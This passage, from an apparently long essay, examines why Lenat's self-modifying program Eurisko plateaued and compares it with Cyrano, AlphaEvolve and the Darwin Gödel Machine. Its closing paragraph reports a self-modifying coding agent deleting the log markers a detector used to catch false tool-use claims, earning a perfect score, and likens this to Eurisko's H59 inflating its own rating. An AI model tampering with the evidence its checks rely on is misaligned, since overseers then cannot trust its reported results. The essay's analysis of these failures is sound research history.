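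Heuristics had the problem from the start because many of their IF and THEN parts were over a page long. Lenat and Brown concluded more generally that a program manipulating only the form of its ideas will discover meaningful things only if someone has chosen a form that fits the meaning.

### From 60 lines to 3

Lenat looked through the heuristics for recurring code and gave each common type its own slot. For instance, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint. He moved the printing instructions into it and left out the details they all shared. He did the same for many other tests and actions until no general IF or THEN slot remained.

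The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Lenat reports that the old operations then began to produce a high percentage of "winners" again, including valuable new heuristics.

Dividing a heuristic's code into slots could make useful changes much easier to find. Suppose a useful change to a 60-line heuristic requires altering two particular lines together. There are 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs of lines, so a program that picks a pair at random has one chance in 1,770 of choosing the right one. Now suppose the same code is in 20 slots of three lines each, and lines that work together share a slot. Each slot contains three pairs, so a program that picks only pairs within a slot has one chance in 60, which is almost 30 times better. The program can also use what it knows about each slot to rule out changes of the wrong type.

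This depends on choosing the right slots. If the two lines belong in different slots, a program that changes one slot at a time will never make the useful change. Lenat therefore thought that a fixed set of slots would eventually fail, as AM's definitions had. New subjects would bring new kinds of structure, the entries would grow long again, and Eurisko would spend its time on useless changes. To prevent this, it had to keep extending its vocabulary.

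Eurisko needed an average of one new type of slot for every seven heuristics, so 700 new heuristics would need 100 new slot types. After splitting up the Parts slot for microchips, the program suggested dividing the list of a chip's terminals too. The blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023) quotes a passage from Lenat and Brown's paper in which they call the need to devise new representations "just as serious a contributor to the bottleneck" as the difficulty of getting knowledge from people. They wrote that they were working on making Eurisko extend its slots automatically.

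The entries in a crowded slot are easy to count, but Eurisko also needed to detect when its slots no longer suited the operations that changed them. Lenat wrote that he was still investigating rules for monitoring this match. If the representation explanation is right, the program in 1983 had no reliable way to detect the cause of its own decline.

The evidence for the explanation has other gaps. Lenat says the hit rate recovered as the pieces of code got shorter, but he doesn't give the rate before or after. The change happened over several years while he was also improving other parts of the program. He admits that his general argument is circular, because he derived his criteria for a suitable field from the same successes and failures he used them to explain. He wrote that only new experiments could test those criteria.

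### A rival explanation of AM's success

In October 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich pointed out in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI discussion list, that nobody had done those experiments (Dietterich, 1987). He listed Lenat's three successive explanations and objected that nobody had rigorously tested any of them. He wrote that more than ten years after AM, researchers still didn't understand why it had worked.

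Dietterich suspected that AM's operations for combining concepts, such as applying a function repeatedly, generated so many interesting results that neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. An exhaustive search with the same operations would take longer, but the extra time would grow polynomially with the size of the problem, not exponentially. He also claimed that AM very rarely used the operations that altered Lisp code, which would make SetOfSets an unusual example.

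He had some evidence. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had developed a set of operations that rediscovered many of AM's concepts by exhaustive search. They produced addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, logarithms and repeated exponentiation without changing the internal code of the starting concepts. This shows that AM's results didn't require edits to Lisp definitions, though AM itself may have used such edits to find them. Shen also had AM's list of discoveries to aim at.

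Dietterich's hypothesis concerns AM, but it may also explain why Eurisko stalled. A fixed set of operations might generate many useful heuristics at first and fewer later, however neatly the program stored them. If so, the remedy would be new operations. Lenat had considered this for AM, but he thought such operations would never appear very often.

### The turn to Cyc

By the time Dietterich wrote, Lenat had given up the representation explanation. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) concluded that the limit had been "the need to have a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine," rather than computing time, as Lenat had expected, or the need to learn new representations, as he had hoped. They used "consensus reality" to mean what nearly everyone knows and seldom states, such as that people can't be in two places at once.

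The article's central claim, the Knowledge Principle, is that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to do a complex task well. The article adds that when a program faces something unexpected, it must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. Both abilities depend on a large stock of knowledge to search.

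Lenat's 1983 paper already contained some support for this view. General methods rarely worked in Eurisko, and it was usually more efficient for a person to write a specific rule for a new situation. He also noticed that a program can't learn more from a simulator than the person who wrote the simulator put into it. A discovery program experimenting in a simulated Newtonian world might find Newton's laws, or Lagrange's reformulation of them, but it would not find Einstein's. Eurisko's fleet battles had the same limitation, since the program could exploit the rulebook but could not learn from the battles anything the rulebook left out.

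Lenat had credited the Traveller wins partly to Eurisko's *lack* of common sense, which seems to conflict with the knowledge explanation. Both views can be right if a program needs common sense when it must judge for itself what is interesting, but not when a simulator can score every idea. That would explain why Eurisko did better at games and chip design than at generating heuristics, where each test was slow and took a lot of computation. But the 1983 paper doesn't describe a case where Eurisko missed a good heuristic because it lacked an everyday fact.

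Lenat acted on the knowledge explanation by building Cyc, a huge knowledge base. *CYC* (Lenat 1995) reports that the project had by then taken a hundred person-years and that the knowledge base contained about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written statements about them. Eurisko had begun its work on mathematics with about 200 concepts. In his 1989 article, Lenat denied having abandoned machine learning and called the lack of a knowledge base like Cyc's "the major bottleneck to automated knowledge acquisition".

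This left the earlier remedy largely untried. Eurisko was only beginning to extend its own vocabulary in 1983, and a year later Lenat was working on something else. Ken Haase, who built his own discovery program, Cyrano, remarked in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that Lenat was unusual in trying to explain a program's problems, since AI researchers usually dropped a project after its first few successes.

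### What Yudkowsky thought around 2000

Yudkowsky had already rejected the knowledge explanation in his 1998 exchange with Hanson. His growth equation allowed for a plateau, but it was about self-improving minds in general and didn't identify what Eurisko lacked. Eurisko may have been stuck at the first of his stages for a seed AI, "unintelligent self-modification", because it could change its rules without understanding what made a rule good. This is an inference from Yudkowsky's messages and design documents, where he didn't draw that conclusion himself.

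### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation when he and Hanson debated on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in a book.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools until it can take over most industries. He accepted that tools can improve one another in a cycle, but argued that these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. He counted at most three in human history that lasted long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. As a real example, he gave Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. By 1968 the team had demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding a few years later, and its tools never made it radically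 more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was "recursivity", which he defined as how fast a competitor's output becomes a resource for its further work or changes its structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had not. A mouse makes a designer slightly faster, but people still do nearly all the designing.

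Eurisko is a harder case for Yudkowsky because its output went back into the program, where a new heuristic could immediately operate on other heuristics. In "Recursion, Magic", he therefore gave a different reason for its failure, which was that its improvements had not led to enough further improvements. Eurisko made its changes either by something like evolution or by following the simple procedures in its rules, neither of which searches the possible programs as a human programmer would. It lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options.

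One of Lenat's experiments supports the idea that guidance matters this much. When Eurisko simulated the evolution of animals, random mutation produced almost no progress. Progress became rapid once heuristics guided the mutations, because a heuristic could make several related changes at once. In a single generation, one animal gained thicker and whiter fur, a thicker layer of fat and smaller ears. But Eurisko had found such heuristics easily, which suggests that it could acquire some guidance for itself. Yudkowsky's explanation requires that it couldn't do the same for changes to its own heuristics. The failed generalisation of H12 is a partial exception, since the program learned from it which changes to avoid.

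Hanson defended Lenat in a post called "I Heart Cyc". He thought Yudkowsky had ignored the explanation given by Lenat, who knew Eurisko best. As Hanson understood it, Lenat had concluded that AI researchers overrate architecture and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat therefore wanted people to enter knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to learn by reading and asking questions. Hanson conceded that one could criticise many of Cyc's design choices, but he expected anyone seriously trying to build an AI to want Cyc's knowledge, even if they had to translate it into another form. He also argued that if architecture matters less than knowledge, an AI is less likely to take off suddenly by improving its architecture.

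Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained hardly any real knowledge. He suggested replacing every English name in its database with an arbitrary symbol and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after this change, but he thought Cyc could do little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that scrambling every word a person spoke or heard would also ruin their conversation, but wouldn't show that they knew nothing.

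Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought Eurisko lacked knowledge, but they disagreed about what kind, and about whether people could supply it by writing down facts. Hanson's appeal to Lenat's authority deserves some weight, though Lenat had changed his mind twice about why these programs slowed down. Yudkowsky's explanation, that Eurisko lacked "insight", does little more than describe the failure until someone specifies how to build insight.

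### A series with a ceiling

Yudkowsky's claim that improvements didn't set off enough further ones has a simple mathematical form. Earlier, *r* was the number of new useful heuristics that each one led to. Now let *k* be the size of each gain compared with the one that made it possible. If the first gain is 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If a program's first gain is 1 and each later gain is *k* times the one before it, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − *k*) for any positive *k* below 1. With *k* = 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total approaches 2. With *k* = 0.9, they are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the total approaches 10. In both cases the program can keep improving forever without passing the limit.

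| Gains so far | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 20 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

After five gains, a program with *k* = 0.9 has improved about two-thirds as much as one with *k* = 1.1. The two would be hard to tell apart at that point because such gains can only be measured roughly, but after 50 gains the difference is enormous. A faster computer would bring each gain sooner, but it wouldn't raise the limit on total improvement unless it also raised *k*.

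In practice *k* is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.2 with each gain. The gains are then 1, 1.2, 1.2, 0.96, 0.58, 0.23 and 0.05, a total of about 5.2, before they stop. Such a program would seem to speed up just before it slowed down. The representation explanation predicts roughly this pattern, because early discoveries make the program's code longer and harder to change until new slots reverse this.

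Nobody has measured *k* for Eurisko. As with *r*, Lenat's published totals don't show which improvements led to others. A measurement would also need a common unit for improvements in fleets, chips and heuristics. Worth can't serve as that unit, because a rule like H59 could inflate it. Lenat also corrected the program every morning, so a measurement from his runs would give *k* for Lenat and Eurisko together. Eurisko's own *k* might have been much lower.

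### What would have removed the limit

The explanations make different predictions about what would have started Eurisko improving again.

| What Eurisko lacked | What should have helped | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good heuristics for new fields (Lenat's dissertation, on AM) | Adding such heuristics | The hit rate hardly rises |
| Slots suited to new fields (Lenat and Brown) | New slots that keep each piece of code short | Code stays short, but changes still fail |
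| Broad knowledge of the world (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | A knowledge base like Cyc's | New heuristics are no better with it |
| Insight into program design (Yudkowsky) | An ability to predict which changes will work | Accurate predictions don't lead to further gains |
| Productive operations (extending Dietterich's hypothesis) | New ways of combining concepts | The new operations mostly yield rubbish |

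Lenat tried the remedy in the first row on AM, but the result was disappointing. Redesigning the slots seems to have helped Eurisko, though he changed other things during the same years. Testing the other remedies would mean changing one thing at a time, running the program without Lenat's morning corrections, and counting its useful discoveries over the same number of hours in each run.

More than one explanation could be true. A program with unsuitable slots may be unable to use extra knowledge, and one with suitable slots may soon exhaust the knowledge it has. Fixing only one of these problems would then bring a burst of progress followed by another plateau. To keep improving, a seed AI would have to find and fix each new problem itself, whereas Lenat did most of this for Eurisko.

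## The case that Lenat did most of the work

Lenat also influenced Eurisko day to day by deciding which of its rules to keep. If the program depended on his judgement, its successes are weak evidence that a program can improve itself. Its slowdown is equally weak evidence of a limit on self-improvement, because the slowdown may only reflect the limits of his time or judgement.

### The morning review

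In his account of the Traveller runs, Lenat says he left Eurisko running overnight on one or more Xerox 1100 Lisp machines and went through the results each morning, or about every 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded "those he understood and liked". At that rate, the 1,300 hours of computing he reported for the game would have included about 108 reviews. Some later accounts play this down. The LessWrong wiki, for instance, says he would "occasionally" remove errors or unpromising heuristics.

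Lenat's regular reviews could have made a big difference. Suppose Eurisko writes 100 heuristics overnight, only 5 of them good, and gives each an equal share of the next night's running time. Without a review, the good ones get 5% of the time. If Lenat removes 90% of the bad ones and keeps all the good ones, 5 good heuristics and an average of 9.5 bad ones remain. The good ones then get about 34% of the time, almost seven times as much, although the program is no better at writing heuristics. These numbers are invented, and Eurisko's own ratings would have caught some of the bad heuristics, but the example shows how a reviewer can make a program look much more capable than it is.

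His rewards may have mattered even more, because the heuristics Eurisko favoured also influenced which new ones it wrote. If Lenat rewarded heuristics partly because he understood them, he was also steering Eurisko towards ideas he would later recognise as good.

He describes this routine only for Traveller, but people intervened in other fields too. Eurisko discovered most of its concepts in number theory, and Lenat then "hand-smoothed" them. For example, he replaced a working but slow factoring method with an efficient one, which helped the program's later work with factors.

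In microchip design, the only other field where Eurisko found both valuable concepts and useful heuristics, an outside expert made one of the main decisions. At first the program combined pieces of semiconductor material and applied electric fields to them. It quickly reinvented well-known devices, including a common type of transistor, because these had short descriptions in the language Lenat's team had defined. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, decided this level was too low, and the team switched to designing the paths along which current flows. They tried systematic searches first, then went back to heuristics. Rules about symmetry almost immediately led Eurisko to a compact device that computed two logical functions at once.

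### What the 60/40 split measures

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the Traveller win and Eurisko about 40%, but he thought it more significant that "neither party could have won alone". By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them, and he recognised the significance of the rest. He also occasionally noticed flawed rules that would have wasted a great deal of time before the program corrected them.

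If neither could have won alone, it isn't clear what the percentages measure. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, credits each participant with the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could join. Here, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds the whole win, so each gets 50%. Lenat must have been weighing something else, perhaps effort or the number of good ideas, but he doesn't say. His split is useful as an admission that he did a lot of the work, but not as a measurement of how much.

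He had said something similar about AM. In his dissertation, *AM*, Lenat (1976) wrote that the program had discovered no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own, but that a person and AM together could sometimes do better research than either alone. He supported this with the example of a theorem-proving program. Two researchers, not the program, recognised that one of its intermediate results was a significant theorem about lattices, a type of mathematical structure.

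A program that generates enough candidates will produce some good ones, and picking those out may be the harder task. A sceptic can therefore accept that Eurisko produced all the new designs and still give Lenat most of the credit.

This argument is weaker for the fleets than for the heuristics. Lenat could influence which rules guided the designs, but the simulator determined which fleet won each battle. Eurisko also found things he did not expect, such as the bug in EQUAL, which existed whether or not he liked the rule that led to it.

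### Ritchie and Hanna on AM

The first published doubts about Lenat's methods concerned AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate a wider problem, that AI researchers were building impressive programs without always clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure".

Their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted in a chapter also titled *AM*, describes an older research style called "look-ma-no-hands". A researcher would write a complex program, get one or two impressive printouts from it, and announce this in papers. Later researchers also explained the principles behind their programs, but sometimes the explanation didn't match the program, and the writer played down or even hid the difference. The program then made the theory look credible, and nobody examined the theory in other ways.

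If AM's published rules were simpler than its code, a reader couldn't tell whether the discoveries came from general heuristics or whether Lenat had built part of the answer into details he didn't publish.

Lenat had drafted a reply by October 1982. He strongly agreed with the moral of the criticism and wished only that the critics had chosen someone else's program. He then answered their specific questions.

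| Question about AM | Lenat's answer |
|---|---|
| How did the program use the rules that suggested new tasks? | He kept them in one big list. When the top task's priority fell below a slowly changing threshold, AM ran them all. |
| Did AM store its rules where the dissertation said? | Not always. Some section headings were sloppy, and he had stored the rules for judging interest differently, though he wished he had thought of the more consistent scheme. |
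| How could a rule begin "After trying to…"? | AM ran the relevant rules twice and kept a detailed record of the current task, so a rule could check what the others had found. |
| Were conditions missing from the printed rules? | Yes. He had left out the first conditions to avoid repeating the section heading in every rule. |
| Did the code combine rules that the dissertation listed separately? | Yes. Three printed rules might be one fairly large piece of code, so in this sense AM had about 150 rules instead of 243. |
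| What was in the parts that he called a "hack"? | Knowledge about writing code in Interlisp, and nothing specific to mathematics or to AM's behaviour. He regretted the word. |

Lenat argued that the dissertation couldn't have been too sloppy, since Ritchie and Hanna had correctly guessed many of the answers. Their guesses show that careful readers could work out some of the missing details, but not that they could have rebuilt the program. He attributed other objections to misunderstanding, particularly of how he had combined the rules. He insisted that the control structure was as simple as he had reported and that the complexity was in some of the rules. He admitted that he had not described those rules in enough detail.

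That admission matters because the rules were supposed to be the source of AM's discoveries. Lenat also conceded that the passages Ritchie and Hanna found obscure were central to how AM worked, because those passages dealt with writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. Lenat and Brown based their explanation of AM's success on those programs, in the paper directly after Ritchie and Hanna's in *Artificial Intelligence*. So the published debate did not overturn AM's discoveries, but it changed the account of what had produced them.

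### Which criticisms apply to Eurisko

Ritchie and Hanna's case study was about AM, and Eurisko's design avoided one of the problems they found. Each Eurisko heuristic was a separate unit made of short pieces of code, so a one-line description was less likely to hide a large procedure. Lenat wrote that he had learned from AM and other research of the time why rules should be separate in the code as well as on paper.

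The risk that the description didn't match the program was greater for Eurisko than for AM, because outsiders had less to check. Lenat printed some of AM's Lisp code in his dissertation and told readers which files to copy if they wanted to "steal" the program. In his 1983 paper on Eurisko, he gives most of the heuristics only in English. For example, he states the rule to choose a nearly extreme solution in one sentence that doesn't explain how the program decided what counted as extreme or how far from the limit to stop.

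Bobrow (1981) knew Lenat's work reasonably well but still had trouble separating the results from the plans. In *Your Paper on Heuristics*, he reviewed a paper that Lenat hoped to publish in *Artificial Intelligence* and complained that the paper read like a funding proposal. He asked how much of the example at the end was "proposed scenario" and how much came from a running program. He also asked whether Lenat could really plot the paper's curves for any of his heuristics, or whether the curves were just a metaphor. He wanted drastic revisions before the journal would publish the paper.

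The paper was probably an early version of "The Nature of Heuristics", published in the journal in 1982. If so, Lenat had a chance to respond to the criticism before publication, and it doesn't apply directly to the version Yudkowsky later read. The 1983 paper is also more concrete, with complete units, dates and running times. But much of its evidence is still selected examples, and readers can't tell how typical they are.

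### The user as evaluator

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who works on self-improving systems, criticised Eurisko more directly in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey he co-wrote, he argued that Eurisko relied heavily on its user for external evaluation, because the user interpreted its output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand, and that it had no truly autonomous way of assigning credit. The survey came 39 years after the thesis, so it may use more modern terms than he did.

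Lenat's description of his morning reviews supports the criticism, but Eurisko could evaluate some of its own work. It rated its concepts, compared fleets through simulated battles, and detected without help that the generalisation of H12 had failed. It needed a person most for judging heuristics. A heuristic's value might become clear only after many tasks, and a rule like H59 could keep a high rating until someone investigated.

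This affects how to interpret the slowdown. A program that depends on a human evaluator can stop improving because it runs out of good ideas or because the evaluator can no longer recognise them. Lenat had no training in fleet or chip design, and he chose those subjects partly because they had few or no human experts. In his 1983 paper he listed four ways AM might have kept up its hit rate, and considered a good interface to a human expert one of the two most plausible. He added that this would be less useful in Eurisko's fields, where there were no experts yet. So Eurisko may have stalled because it needed a better evaluator, in which case the slowdown would be weak evidence about a program that could evaluate its own work.

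### The missing experiments

The obvious test is to run the program without its user. Lenat knew this was an issue, since his dissertation includes the interactions between user and system among its criteria for judging AM. His experiments on AM included changing its Worth numbers, concepts and heuristics, and AM tolerated more of this than he had expected. When he gave it a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, it was almost as productive there as in its original field. His 1983 paper describes no comparable experiments on Eurisko.

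Dietterich still called AM a "methodological failure", though not a unique one, because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. His complaint applies at least as strongly to Eurisko, which other researchers couldn't get from Lenat. Years later, a commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* searched for later work and found "essentially no followup", apart from Haase's claim to have improved on the program.

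A good follow-up would start several copies of Eurisko with the same heuristics. One group would run alone, and a person would review a second group every 12 hours. In a third group, the experimenter would delete as many heuristics as the reviewer did, but at random. If the reviewed copies did best, the person's judgement would explain the improvement. If random deletion worked just as well, the benefit would have come from keeping the program small. Lenat's published results can't distinguish these possibilities because every Traveller result came from a program he was reviewing.

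### The code found in 2023

Such an experiment became more realistic on 24 November 2023, when White_Flame noticed that Lenat's dissertation invited readers to steal AM, and searched for the file names it gave. The search led to Lenat's directory in SAILDART, the archive of old Stanford files. The files had been password-protected until his death, so earlier searches had not found them. When asked in recent decades, Lenat had said that he had not kept a copy of AM or Eurisko.

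The directory contains AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. AM has its own area, but the Eurisko and Traveller files are mixed in with other material and were harder to identify. After a first reading, White_Flame thought the code "might be complete", but didn't establish whether the surviving Traveller files include all 146 units Lenat wrote for the game, a working battle simulator, or the heuristics Eurisko had when it designed each winning fleet.

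A programmer called seveno4 later got Eurisko running in Medley, a revived version of Interlisp for modern computers, reportedly "with almost no changes". The adapted copy comes with instructions for compiling and starting it, but they don't report any discoveries. Neither the instructions nor White_Flame's account claims that anyone has reproduced a published result, such as the winning fleets or the 11 valuable heuristics from mathematics.

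Readers can now compare the printed rules with the code in the AM files, which can help with Ritchie and Hanna's questions. But in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame dates this version to about 1977, a year after the dissertation. Lenat said that some rules moved from month to month, so a difference between the printed rules and this code doesn't necessarily mean that he misdescribed the earlier program.

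### What the code can settle

The recovered code already shows that there was a real program behind Lenat's papers, despite suspicions that there wasn't. Researchers can also use it to check how the surviving version calculated Worth, whether that version had the protected layer Lenat added after H59, and how its heuristics compare with his English summaries. If the Traveller simulator works, they can test whether a simple search finds similar fleets without Eurisko's heuristics.

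The files may also record whether a person or a heuristic created each surviving concept. Counting the MyCreator slots that name a heuristic would give a rough estimate of how much of the surviving knowledge base the program wrote.

The count would still miss much of Lenat's contribution. A heuristic he deleted would have left no unit to count. A concept he had improved by hand could still be credited to the heuristic that first created it. Another slot, MyInitialWorth, records a unit's original rating if the rating later changed, so researchers can see that a heuristic gained or lost value, but not whether the program or Lenat made the change.

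Session logs would be better evidence, because they can record what a person did, as the March 1981 log does. But settling the dispute about the fleets would take a nearly complete series of logs from the weeks before each tournament. Observations by Lenat's colleagues could also help. Hayes-Roth (1983), working with Michael Genesereth, wrote a three-page review of the Eurisko project that May for Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project. The review is now in the university's archives.

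Without such records, people can still test Eurisko by running it unsupervised. They would have to run it many times, because it makes some changes at random and a single run could succeed or fail by luck. If several runs started from Lenat's original fleet and arrived at large numbers of small, heavily armoured ships, the sceptical case would be much weaker, at least for Traveller. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the cause could be a missing file, the wrong version of the program, or Lenat's absence.

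## Whether the limit was Eurisko's or general

Running the recovered code unsupervised could show how much Eurisko did on its own, but not whether a different self-modifying program would have kept improving. Readers who saw Eurisko as a precedent disagree on this point with those who saw it as evidence of a general limit. If Eurisko stalled because of its own design, a later program that had what Eurisko lacked should have gone further, but if self-improving programs tend to stall whatever their design, that program should eventually have stalled too.

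### Haase's Cyrano

Ken Haase started building Cyrano, his version of Eurisko, at MIT in about 1985. He had studied the published reports, talked with Lenat and spent some hours using Eurisko at the Xerox PARC research centre. The prototype copied most of Eurisko's control structure and its way of storing concepts. In his 1986 memo, Haase reports that the prototype duplicated about half of what Lenat had reported for AM. Starting with operations on sets, Cyrano derived numbers and several operations on them.

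Haase's work is the nearest thing to an independent replication, but it reproduced AM's mathematics, not Eurisko's fleets or new heuristics. Haase also knew AM's results in advance.

Haase agreed with Lenat and Brown that small changes to a concept's code must produce meaningful concepts, but he thought a discovery program must also be able to use each new concept as input to the procedure that created it. He called this condition closure. One of AM's rules meets it. If some but not all examples of one class also belong to another, the rule defines the overlap as a new class. Because the result is a class, AM can apply the same rule to it again. AM reached the prime numbers this way, after noticing that some factorisations consist of exactly two numbers.

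A rule called CANONIZE did not meet the condition, although AM's move into arithmetic depended on it. AM had one test for whether two lists were identical and another for whether they were the same size. CANONIZE searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size became identical, and found that it could replace every element with the symbol T. The lists (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T), which can stand for the number three. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". But CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting elements, and the new lists had no varied elements to change. Haase reports that AM used the rule only once.

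Closure makes further discovery possible, but it makes the search much larger. Suppose a program has ten concepts and can combine any two, in either order. It can form 100 new concepts in the first cycle, about 12,000 in the second and more than 140 million in the third. The program therefore also needs a way to decide which concepts to keep.

Haase designed the second version of Cyrano to guarantee closure. It stored every concept as a type in a single network and built new types only by combining existing ones or adding simple tests. In place of CANONIZE, it grouped lists into classes, such as all lists with five elements, and carried operations over to the classes, so that joining two lists became adding two numbers. Haase also dropped Eurisko's numerical task priorities and had the program work through groups of related tasks.

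By March 1987 this version of Cyrano was still unfinished, and Haase wrote that it had not advanced far enough to show how to prune unpromising abstractions. His one partial method was to discard a way of grouping things if the groups overlapped too much. Cyrano could add to its vocabulary but had no general way to judge the additions.

Cyrano supports a modified version of the representation explanation, in which new concepts must both suit the program's operations and have short definitions. It also suggests that fixing the representation exposes a second problem, the lack of a good judge. But Haase published no hit rates for either version, and he changed the representation, the control structure and the priorities together, so his work can't show how much closure helped.

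Haase thought part of the problem was general. Like Lenat, he expected any program of this kind to outgrow its heuristics and need to revise them. If he was right, continued discovery requires self-modification, though Eurisko shows that self-modification isn't enough.

### Language models as the source of changes

Eurisko and Cyrano both relied on hand-written rules to propose changes. Newer systems use a language model, a program trained on a large amount of human writing and code to predict text. Ren and colleagues argue that this removes an old bottleneck, because earlier self-improving programs had to search enormous spaces of low-level code, while a language model can concentrate on changes that make sense to a programmer.

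AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to search for better algorithms. A user supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. The models propose edits, the system scores the edited programs, and the best ones become the starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also sped up a key calculation in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

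*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a useful test: self-improvement is recursive if a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. AlphaEvolve mostly fails this test because it keeps better solutions rather than a better version of itself. The Gemini result passes only indirectly because Google's engineers had to deploy the faster code and train a new model.

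The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, comes closer to Eurisko. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests changes instead of requiring a proof. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus ordinary code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent examines its failures on programming tasks, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system scores the new agent on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and adds it to an archive if it works. It then chooses the next agents to modify from that archive.

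Its designers reported that 80 of these cycles raised the agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model itself did not change, but the agent gained improvements such as better tools for editing files and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them.

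The designers also ran a comparison that Lenat never reported for Eurisko. They had the original agent write every change, so that improved agents could not make further improvements, and progress levelled off sooner. This is evidence that some of the gains built on earlier ones. It doesn't show that the gains would continue, because 80 cycles is a short run and the language model's own ability may limit them. The result also depends on the choice of coding as the skill to improve, since the agent modifies itself by rewriting its code. Getting better at fleet design would not have helped Eurisko write heuristics.

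These systems weaken the claim that Eurisko's basic problem was the length of its code. Lenat had to divide heuristics into pieces of about three lines before changes to them made sense. A language model can edit ordinary programs many times that length because it doesn't choose its changes blindly. The short pieces may therefore have been a substitute for understanding the code.

It's harder to say which kind of understanding explains language models' success, because they have both the broad knowledge that Lenat thought Eurisko needed and some of the programmer's insight that Yudkowsky thought it needed. Their success gives little support to Lenat's method of supplying the knowledge, since they learn from text, while Cyc's staff entered facts by hand.

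The automatic tests are another possible cause, and the systems differ from Eurisko in other ways too.

| | Eurisko | Cyrano, second version | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Heuristics, with some random choices | Heuristics attached to types | Language models | A language model inside the agent |
| Main things it changes | Concepts, heuristics and slots | Concepts and groups of tasks | Solutions to the user's problem | The agent's own code |
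| Judge of the changes | Worth, simulations and Lenat | Examples and counterexamples | The user's automatic test | Coding benchmarks |

The newer systems also run on far faster computers. A cleaner experiment could use the recovered Eurisko code. One version would let a language model propose changes to heuristics but still judge the heuristics by Worth. A second would let Eurisko propose the changes but judge each heuristic by an independent test, such as how many useful concepts the program found with and without it. A third would combine the language model with the independent test. The main shortage was knowledge or insight if the first version improved the most, and evaluation if the second did.

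### Programs that judge themselves

Evidence from other language-model systems suggests that the judge matters a great deal. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. In Self-Refine, one of its examples, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the answers stop improving after a few rounds. The paper also cites an experiment in which models without outside feedback failed to correct their reasoning errors and often made their answers worse. These models have far more knowledge than Eurisko did, so knowledge alone doesn't prevent a plateau.

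Zhang and colleagues suspect a deeper limit, which they compare to one proposed by the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought that machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. By analogy, a program might need to be able to simulate its own operation before it could keep improving itself. Current language models have only partial access to their own workings, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that they meet this requirement.

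The paper presents this threshold as a hypothesis and states that nobody has a suitable measure of a language model's complexity. Eurisko also gives some reason to doubt that limited self-access is the main obstacle. It could read its heuristics and about half of its own functions, more direct access than a language model has to the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It still made poor changes, because reading a rule doesn't show whether a different one would work better.

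An automatic test can answer that question, but a program may learn to exploit the test. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine found this when they asked it to stop its agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected false claims with special markers in the agent's logs. One modified agent removed the code that logged the markers, so the detector found no false claims and gave it a perfect score. Like H59, the agent changed the evidence used to score it but left the scoring procedure alone. The designers caught it by reading its code and logs, much as Lenat had caught H59.

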